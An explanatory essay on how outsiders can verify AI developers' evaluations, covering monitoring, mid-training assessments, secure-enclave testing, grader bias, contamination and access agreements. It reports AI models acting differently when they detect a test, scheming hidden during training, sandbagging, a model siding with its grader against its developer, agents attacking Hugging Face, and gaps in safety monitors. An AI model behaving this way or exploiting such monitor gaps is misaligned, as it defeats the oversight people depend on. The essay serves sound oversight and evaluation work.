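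Tests built from real conversations can estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary work, but they can easily miss behavior that occurs once in a million tasks. They also require private conversations, and the developer holds most of these. OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations before using them in such tests, and suspects that this sometimes causes its monitor to report wrongly that the model invented facts. Outsiders can use conversations that people have made public, but these may differ from a developer's actual traffic.

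### Monitoring after release

Monitoring a model in use is the closest equivalent to the fuel meters in European cars. With Astra, OpenAI began automatically checking all outside use in which the model operates tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Such monitoring can reveal problems in situations no tester thought of, but only after customers have encountered them.

Automated monitors also make mistakes. OpenAI tested its monitor for GPT-5.5 on real examples from inside the company. It correctly flagged 21 serious cases 97.6% of the time and 63 borderline ones 69% of the time. When OpenAI removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to simulate an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, the monitor rated fewer than half of the serious cases high enough for routine human review.

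The monitor intrudes heavily on customers' privacy because it processes their work, and staff may read what it flags. The developer also controls the monitor and the records, so outsiders have to trust the developer's count unless it lets someone check.

### Examining the model's internals

Probes can show whether a model internally treats a situation as a test, even if it doesn't mention one. Researchers can also weaken that internal signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

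This work needs access to the model's internal numbers, though not to customers' conversations. Developers of commercial models guard those numbers as trade secrets. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same tools as the developer's own testers, perhaps in isolated facilities. The experiments also take a lot of computing. Heidari and colleagues ran 3,374 of them on four fairly small models and their earlier versions. Changing the signal can also affect other behaviour directly, as the work on QwQ-32B showed.

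### Testing versions from the middle of training

METR has warned that it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before release can't rule this out.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training as well. Apollo is worried about *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Signs of it might appear partway through training and then disappear from view. The proposal has three parts:

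- Evaluators test intermediate versions of the model. This can catch a tendency that is no longer visible in the final version, but can't show whether training rewarded it.
- Evaluators inspect the training data, tasks and rewards. This can show whether the model behaved that way in training itself, and whether one faulty dataset or a broader pressure was responsible.
- The developer shares a record of the problems it noticed and what it did about them. This can show whether it kept training away the visible signs of a problem without fixing the cause.

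Apollo compared versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that, in one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with whoever was grading it, against the developer's wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This is only one scenario, but testing the late version alone would have missed the change.

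Assessments can run alongside training, so they needn't delay a release. The main obstacle is protecting the developer's secrets. A developer can keep bulk data on its own machines and limit copying, but an evaluator who learns a valuable training method can't unlearn it, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research also admits that nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside experiments, so nobody knows exactly what to look for. It plans to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it a stake in their adoption.

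### Confirming which model is running

None of these methods proves that customers get the model that evaluators tested. A *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed record of the code it ran, could help. In August 2026 Google and the auditing institute AVERI reported using one to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, after both had approved the code.

In the pilot, AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and verified the record. The model could run on one chip, but many leading models are too large for that. The extra computing cost was under 5%, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, according to MINT Research. The enclave protected the secrets of both sides, but its record covered only the evaluation. To confirm what customers receive, the developer would have to produce matching records from the computers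 that serve them.

A simpler check is to repeat part of the evaluation through an ordinary customer account, at release and at intervals afterwards. This needs no access to secrets or to other people's conversations. A large difference in results would show that something had changed, as Epoch's test of the public o3 did, but the evaluator would still have to ask the developer whether the cause was the model, its settings or its safeguards.

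## Hiding the questions from the tested party and the identity from the scorer

An evaluator who repeats a test through a customer account sends the questions to the developer's computers each time, and the questions may end up in the training data for the developer's next model. Hiding them keeps the developer from preparing for the test. Whoever marks the answers usually knows which model wrote them, and hiding the model's name prevents the scorer's hopes from influencing the marks. People call both safeguards "blinding", but a test can have one without the other.

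### Assessors who know which patients got the treatment

In a clinical trial, somebody has to judge whether each patient got better. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues looked for trials in which two assessors had judged the same outcome, one knowing which treatment each patient received and the other not knowing. Because both assessors judged the same trial, differences between trials can't explain a gap between their judgments.

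*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its benefit on outcomes that call for judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had improved, their odds ratios were 0.64 times those of blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). Where a blinded assessor would have found a modest benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.80, an assessor who knew the treatment would have found about 0.51. On rating scales, knowing the treatment exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40), about three-quarters of the average benefit of antidepressants in the FDA's files.

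The same review pooled four studies that compared trials with blinded assessors to trials without them, and found essentially no difference. Those studies mixed outcomes that need judgement with ones that don't, such as death, which may have diluted the effect. But *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a larger review, got similar results with and without the objective outcomes. It concluded that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits, with moderate certainty from comparisons within trials and low certainty from comparisons between them.

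In some trials, patients score their own outcomes. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, patients who knew which treatment they were receiving exaggerated its effect by 0.56 standard deviations, and by more when the treatment was an invasive procedure. The paper adds that no statistical method can reliably remove this bias afterwards.

### New York teachers who marked their own school's exams

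High school students in New York State must pass the Regents exams to graduate. For years, teachers marked the exams of their own school's students, including the essays. The exams are scored from 0 to 100, and the most important pass mark is 65.

Andrews (2016) reported in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* that New York City students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. With honest marking, the two scores should be about equally common. Students couldn't have aimed for 65, because only the graders had the chart that converted points into final scores. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just short of a pass mark, or about 6% of all exams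 in the main subjects.

A rule meant to improve accuracy made this easier. Schools had to mark maths and science exams a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, with different teachers judging the written answers. No such rule covered exams just above the pass mark. Even honest re-marking would have raised the pass rate, because it could correct mistakes that left students just below the pass mark but not mistakes that put them just above it.

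The state ended the re-marking in 2011, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it had teachers from other schools mark the exams at a few central locations, and the manipulation disappeared. No school kept the old rules for comparison, and a newspaper investigation had already exposed the practice, so some teachers might have stopped anyway. Still, each drop coincided with a change in the rules.

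Dee and colleagues concluded that many teachers inflated scores to spare students the consequences of failing. Scores had bunched in much the same way before federal law began to penalise schools for poor results, and neither school rankings nor performance pay explained why some schools inflated far more than others. Within a school, the extent of inflation depended on which teachers were marking. Removing bonuses alone would therefore not have addressed the apparent main cause.

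The 2012 reform gave the marking to people who didn't know the students and whose own school had nothing to gain. The study can't fully separate the effects of these two changes, but its findings on teachers' motives suggest that not knowing the students mattered more. Teachers had inflated scores out of kindness, with mixed results. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics.

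### When the grader is an AI model

Evaluators often use an AI model to grade another model's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Taking the name off an answer may not hide its author from such a grader. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those of other models and people. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries better, the models also favoured those summaries more.

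A model may prefer its own answer because it is biased or because the answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separated the two explanations by using mathematics, factual and programming questions whose answers can be checked. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers. But when a strong model answered wrongly, it was more likely than a weak one to prefer its wrong answer.

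The bias extends to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared AI graders with human ratings and found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same company. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that graders also favoured models trained on text that the grader had written. Developers commonly train models on other models' output, so a grader from a rival company isn't necessarily neutral. These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the bias in current graders may be quite different.

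Researchers have tested several remedies. Making the grader reason at length before deciding reduced its preference for its own wrong answers. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) used a panel of smaller models from different companies, which showed less favouritism than a single large grader and cost less than a seventh as much. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) altered the grader's internal numbers, which removed up to 97% of the undeserved self-preference but made the grader less stable when its original judgement had been right.

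An evaluator can avoid this problem when a program can check the answers, as with most mathematics problems. Otherwise, it can mix in answers from several unnamed models, use graders from more than one company and have people mark a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer. Human reviewers need the same protection. METR's reviewers, for example, could decide whether a model had cheated without being told whose model it was. A model's style may still reveal its identity, and rewriting the answers to disguise that style could remove evidence the reviewers need.

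### How a model learns the questions

Even a neutral grader will give full marks to a model that has memorised the answers. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A developer may also keep the questions that evaluators send to its online service and later train on them, perhaps without anyone noticing that they include a test. During the test, a model with internet access may look up the answers.

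Suppose a model can solve 40% of a certain kind of problem, and a fifth of the questions in a benchmark have leaked. If it gets all the leaked ones right, it will score

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 40% = 52%.

Nothing in the answers would necessarily reveal the extra 12 points.

Trask, Messing and colleagues' (2026) technical report on the Gemini pilot, in *Double Blind Evals*, cites two studies of leaked benchmark data. One found strong evidence of leaks in roughly half of 31 models. The other found that leaked questions inflate scores more when there are more of them and when the model is larger. Larger models' scores usually attract the most attention.

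Leaked questions can also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer trains its model to refuse the particular dangerous requests in a hazard evaluation, the model will pass, but it may still answer similar requests that are worded differently.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath, the benchmark on which OpenAI and Epoch AI reported very different scores for o3, also led to a dispute about who should see the questions. Epoch commissioned the problems from mathematicians and presented the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI was paying for it. It acknowledged the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's score. Some of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

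OpenAI also had access to a large part of the problems and their solutions. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote that Epoch had been wrong not to be more open, and that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would check results independently on a separate set that OpenAI had not seen.

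Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement, and Epoch's lower score for o3 doesn't show it, since both the model and the problems had changed. But a promise not to train on the problems addresses only part of the risk. A developer that holds the problems can also test several versions of its model or harness on them and announce the best one, which inflates the score much as private testing on Chatbot Arena can.

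If a model does much better on questions its developer has seen than on unseen questions of the same difficulty, outsiders can use the gap as a rough estimate of how much the developer's access helped. Someone has to make sure that the two sets are equally hard, and with only a few dozen unseen questions, chance alone could hide a moderate gap.

### Private test sets and the limits of a promise

Evaluators usually guard against contamination with a private test set, which they never publish. NIST, the US standards institute, has set up a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in an isolated environment. Its first three tasks involve image analysis.

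An evaluator can easily hide its questions from the developer of an open-weight model, because it can run the model on its own computers. To test a commercial model, it usually has to send the questions to the developer's service, which exposes them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the benchmark's "semi-private" set, because testing it on the fully private set would have exposed those puzzles.

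Many evaluators rely on developers' promises not to keep the questions. An honest developer may still break such a promise by accident, for example if an engineer turns on logging to fix a fault, and the evaluator would probably never find out.

The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, but these are very valuable to competitors. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no outside evaluator has ever received a leading model's weights just to keep its test questions secret. Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy, since each side needs something the other has good reason to withhold.

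One drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes, so readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement about which questions are fair and which answers are right.

### The Gemini pilot, step by step

The pilot announced on 27 August 2026 tried to solve this problem with a secure enclave. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and the code that runs it. MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, supplied prompts from AILuminate, its test of whether models give harmful answers. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI ran the evaluation that used these prompts and took no payment for it. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own prompts, about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The non-profit OpenMined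 supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the pilot.

The enclave was a protected machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip of this kind. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The machine also encrypts its working memory with a temporary key that exists only while the enclave is running, so anyone who obtained the memory could not read it.

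The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe works like this:

1. The developer prepares its weights and code, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
2. One of them starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Both ask the enclave for its signed fingerprint and compare it with the software they expect.
4. Each sends its secret material into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
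5. Each reviews the other's code, with the commercially secret parts blacked out, and decides whether to approve it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the output to whoever they agreed should get it.

In AVERI's evaluation, only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. If the software worked as intended, Google never received the prompts in readable form and AVERI never received the weights.

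The blacked-out code is the hardest part, because it could copy the prompts and send them away. The design therefore breaks programs down into basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that reveal no trade secrets. The evaluator can approve the hidden lines without reading them, because software checks that they use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

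OpenMined had tried an earlier version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Attestable Audits* (2025) tested a similar idea on ordinary processors, where running a model cost about 22 times as much as on a graphics chip and was 100 times slower. Graphics chips with built-in protection removed most of the extra cost and delay, so the 2026 pilot could use a commercial model.

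### What AVERI had to take on trust

The pilot did not fully follow its design. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code, because Gemini relies on Google's proprietary routines and replacing them all with public ones would have been too much work.

Outsiders also couldn't fully verify the operating system. Its source code is public, and ideally anyone could rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. But each build uses a private signing key, so outsiders can't reproduce it exactly. They could see that the enclave was running the version Google had approved, but couldn't prove for themselves that this version came from the public code.

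Relying on Google to sign and verify the enclave's record also weakened the protection. An enclave normally protects its users from the company that owns the computers, provided that company doesn't conspire with the chip's manufacturer. Here, that company's own model was being tested. In the full design, each participant checks the record independently, without relying on a central service.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), on Google DeepMind's website, states without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report is more careful and lists the gaps in this protection, but half of its 30 authors are listed at Google, and the lead author belongs to both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges early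 funding from Google. All the participants have a stake in the method's success, and no outsider has reported trying to break it.

The pilot still gave AVERI much better protection than an ordinary test through Google's online service, where the prompts arrive in readable form. An engineer could no longer leak them just by leaving a log switched on. To get them deliberately, someone at Google would probably have had to hide an instruction in the uninspected code or interfere with the verification. The pilot therefore protects well against accidental leaks but less well against a determined developer. Running the enclave in another company's cloud, with an outside body verifying the record, would reduce the dependence on Google.

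### Is "double-blind" the right name?

In a double-blind medical trial, typically neither the patients nor the people assessing them know who got which treatment. In the pilot, AVERI knew it was testing Google's model, and its own staff graded the answers. If they wanted Gemini to do well or badly, the enclave did nothing to prevent that from influencing the grades. Bucknall and colleagues' term, "mutual privacy", describes the pilot more accurately than "double-blind".

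Trask and colleagues use "double-blind" to mean that each side hides what it owns from the other, and the pilot largely achieved that. The scoring wasn't blind, though readers who know the term from medicine will assume it was. The model wasn't blind either, because it had to read the prompts and could have recognised them as a test.

AVERI could have added blind scoring without changing the hardware. Someone other than the graders could have collected answers to the same prompts from several models, running open-weight ones on AVERI's own computers to keep the prompts secret, and shuffled the answers before grading. This would have taken more work, including more grading. It might be especially worthwhile for a safety test, since the grader often has to decide whether a vague or partial answer is harmful.

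None of the participants published a score for Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the model did, or whether it would have done better on prompts Google had already seen. AILuminate also has practice prompts, and comparing Gemini's results on those with its results on the reserve would have given a first answer to the second question.

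## Giving outsiders the evidence and the right to publish

Readers learn little from even a well-blinded evaluation if the developer decides what the evaluator may see and publish, or if only the developer gets the findings, as in the Gemini pilot. A drug company also runs its own tests and holds the data, but it must give them to a regulator that can redo the analysis and reject the company's conclusion.

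### How the FDA reworks a company's figures

When a company applies to sell a drug in the United States, it sends the FDA the *patient-level data* from its trials. These are the measurements for each patient, with code numbers in place of names, whereas a journal article usually contains only averages. The FDA's statisticians try to reproduce the company's main result, then check whether it holds under different analytical choices. For example, if the company assumed that patients who dropped out stayed as ill as they were at their last visit, the statisticians can assume instead that those patients got worse and see whether the drug still beats the placebo. Inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the data with medical records, because re-analysing invented data would give the same false result.

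The agency can also re-examine how companies classified side effects. In 2004 it combined 24 antidepressant trials covering more than 4,400 children and adolescents. The companies had recorded suicidal behaviour under inconsistent terms, so the FDA asked experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug. About 4% of patients on antidepressants had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo, though none of the patients had killed themselves. The FDA then required the drugs' labels to carry its most prominent type of warning.

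Patient-level data can't fix a trial that used a weak comparison drug. The FDA also doesn't normally publish the data, so a doctor may still depend on an article by researchers the drug company paid.

### Study 329

Study 329 was a trial of paroxetine, an antidepressant that SmithKline Beecham sold as Paxil and Seroxat. According to the medical news site MDedge, it enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 whose major depression had lasted at least eight weeks. They took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant) or a placebo. When the researchers published their results in 2001, they concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". 1boringoldman, a blogger who later helped re-analyse the trial, quotes this conclusion in *study 329 vi*.

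Fourteen years later, *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the full data according to the trial's original plan. Scores on the Hamilton depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily produce differences that small (p = 0.20), and neither drug did significantly better than placebo on any outcome in the plan. The reanalysis also reports more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine and more heart problems on imipramine.

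The 2001 article had reached the opposite conclusion partly by relying on outcomes that weren't in the original plan. It had also labelled some suicidal behaviour "emotional lability", which a reader could easily take to mean mood swings.

The re-analysts had stakes too. Two of them disclosed that they had worked as experts for plaintiffs in lawsuits over paroxetine. The plan left them little freedom in judging whether the drug worked, but more in judging its harms, because somebody has to decide what counts as suicidal behaviour. They checked the original forms for only about a third of the patients, because the company made them view the forms through a slow remote connection. But they put their data in a public archive, so a sceptic can repeat the work.

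The FDA never approved paroxetine for adolescents. But doctors may prescribe an approved drug to patients it was not approved for, and those who looked for evidence found a favourable article. Giving the data to a regulator did not correct what everyone else was reading. Le Noury and colleagues wanted regulators to require access to trial data and plans.

### What an AI evaluator gets to see

An AI evaluator who wants non-public information usually has to sign a contract with the developer. Brundage and colleagues note that the public can rarely read these contracts, although their terms limit what an evaluation can find.

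*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of access to the model itself. With *black-box* access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. *Grey-box* access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability of each possible next word, which can make measurements less noisy. With *white-box* access, evaluators can examine all the internal numbers and retrain the model, for instance to test whether a little training would bring out a dangerous skill.

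Safety filters may prevent outsiders who test the commercial version of a model from learning what the underlying model can do. A *helpful-only* version, which doesn't refuse requests, removes most of that obstacle. Reading the model's reasoning can also show whether the model was unable to do a dangerous task, refused it, or did badly on purpose.

Evaluators often get little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. In a few days an evaluator can run tests it has already built, but it may not be able to fix a broken test harness or follow up a strange result. A short deadline therefore tends to favour the developer in a hazard evaluation.

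Testing a model does not reveal how the company uses it internally or who reads the alarms from its monitoring system. For a review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The existing documents are probably the hardest to slant, since most weren't written for an evaluator. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR would want broader access when investigating why a model misbehaved: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data for similar incidents.

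The developer can also limit what outside investigators examine. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack had begun in May.

An evaluator doesn't need such a contract to test an open-weight model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. Those developers couldn't shorten the tests or delay the reports, but METR didn't get their internal documents.

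### Four levels of assurance

Readers often can't tell from an evaluator's conclusion how much evidence the evaluator had. Brundage and colleagues propose labelling audits with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column of this table is partly inferred from their descriptions.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines a particular system | The system behaved as described under test, if the company's information was right |
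| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public evidence, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | The company's main safety claims fit its internal evidence, though it may have hidden something |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted about the company's systems and procedures | The claims probably hold even if parts of the company's own account are wrong |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception | The company did not mislead the auditor about anything important |

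Suppose a developer says its staff review every serious alarm from the system that monitors its models. An auditor at the lowest level might have to accept this claim. At AAL-2, the auditor could read the alarm records and interview the staff. At AAL-4, it could also establish that nobody had deleted records.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They recommend it as a starting point for leading developers in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They don't think anyone can yet do an audit at the top two levels. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its main assumptions stop being true, since a new model or a change of settings can make a report misleading within days.

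These labels describe how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusions, but they don't guarantee that the auditor may publish them.

### METR's terms with four companies

In its earliest work with developers, METR had no right to publish. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR ran its pilots with GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and that METR should not get credit for having "audited" either model. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to the company for approval.

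For a report published in May 2026, METR negotiated better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risks from AI agents that they were using internally in February and March. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
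2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but they had no right to approve the report.

The companies therefore controlled some of the evidence that readers saw, but not METR's conclusions. This is better than giving companies a veto over the conclusions, which would let them block an unfavourable draft.

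But METR says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. This could bias the report in the same way that unpublished failed trials bias the evidence on a drug, because a company with something to hide has the most reason to leave. METR could have promised to publish the number of companies that dropped out, although in such a small industry readers might guess which ones.

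Companies could also remove or anonymise their own non-public information. METR noted these changes in the report only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. The report leaves out some interesting supporting details without any note.

METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant. An editor with no stake might have made many of the same decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but the agents in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiment were also confident that their role had barely affected them.

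### What Anthropic redacted

From August to October 2026, METR had even closer access at Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Over eleven weeks, they did the work of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

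Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

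Readers therefore know METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they can't check most of the best evidence for this. The table at least shows where evidence was redacted. Without the right to disclose redactions, METR would have had to present the remaining evidence as if it were complete.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined on 4 December. White wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He agreed there was a case for not publishing such material, but said Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence,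 and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's request fits Brundage and colleagues' recommendation of a shortened report for the public and a complete one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A committee of politicians may lack the expertise to judge the evidence and could leak it, but it could hire a specialist to read it under a confidentiality agreement. Unlike Byrne, who could only ask for the evidence, the FDA has the expertise to judge it and the power to insist on seeing it.

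METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite these terms. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

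A company can also keep a narrower right to redact. In 2026 Anthropic let METR and two university groups study about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a tool that protects users' privacy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says its contracts let it review the results only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and information that would help people misuse its models. The groups could otherwise publish findings that embarrassed the company. These grounds sound reasonable, but "confidential information" can cover almost anything a company hasn't published, so who decides whether a disputed fact is confidential matters more than the contract.

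### What counts as "appropriate" access in Europe

Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with EU law. The code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. According to Charnock and colleagues, the code doesn't specify what any of these involves.

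The researchers suggest matching each phrase to a level of access. "Best practice" would mean black-box access and minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update. "The state of the art" would add access to some of the model's internals and substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities. "More innovative" would mean white-box access and comprehensive information, for example when a decision to release the model depends on the evaluators' results. The researchers' reading isn't binding, so a developer could defend black-box access as "best practice" even for a very capable model.

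The Code is more specific about testing after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. They may not delay publication for more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the danger.

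Where no such rules apply, a developer can refuse access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

### Researchers whom nobody invited

An AI developer can close a researcher's account, whereas Volkswagen couldn't switch off a car that the West Virginia team was driving. Developers' terms of use often forbid trying to get around a model's safeguards, even though safety researchers may need to do so. Researchers may also worry that the company will sue them or accuse them of breaking a law against computer misuse.

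A *safe harbour* is a promise to protect people from such consequences if they follow certain rules. Under the EU Code's safe harbour, signatories agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's published procedure for reporting flaws. But the promise seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so a student with an ordinary account may not be protected.

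Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for research and auditing, provided people follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone who causes real harm escapes responsibility by calling it research. Developers have a similar worry, because a criminal looking for instructions and a researcher testing whether the model will provide them may type the same prompts. Registering researchers in advance would help developers tell the two apart, but a developer that keeps the register can again choose its critics. A university or public body could keep it instead.

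Even with legal protection, an uninvited researcher has only black-box access to a commercial model and can't find out why it behaves as it does.

### Theft, misuse and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues explain that even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal its size and design. Testing safeguards produces a list of ways around them, which criminals could use. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one who works with several companies may unintentionally carry useful ideas between them.

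Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its computers and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

Evaluators reply that these risks are manageable. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and rooms where outsiders can read documents but not take them away. A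 developer can also let evaluators run certain experiments on a model's internals without giving them a copy of the model.

Close access can also make a developer more secure. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, found more vulnerabilities.

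Outside evaluation also takes up employees' time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard terms to shorten negotiations. Neither would help much if an evaluator needed six weeks and the company planned to launch in two, which is another reason to give evaluators long assignments.

The evaluators have the better case on access, though it rests more on experience in other industries than on AI's record, because few outsiders have seen AI developers' valuable secrets. The case for redaction depends on the material. A training method can lose its value once a competitor reads about it, so a developer has a strong claim to keep it out of a public report. It has a much weaker claim to hide how often a safeguard failed, as long as the report doesn't explain how to make it fail. When the two sides disagree,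 an outsider bound to secrecy could read the passage and decide, as a judge can examine a disputed document in private. In METR's 2026 agreements, the company had the final say over its own information.

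## Making a false report cost more than a bad result

An evaluator with access to the evidence and the right to publish can expose a false report, but other companies will still be tempted to file one if the company that was caught loses little.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

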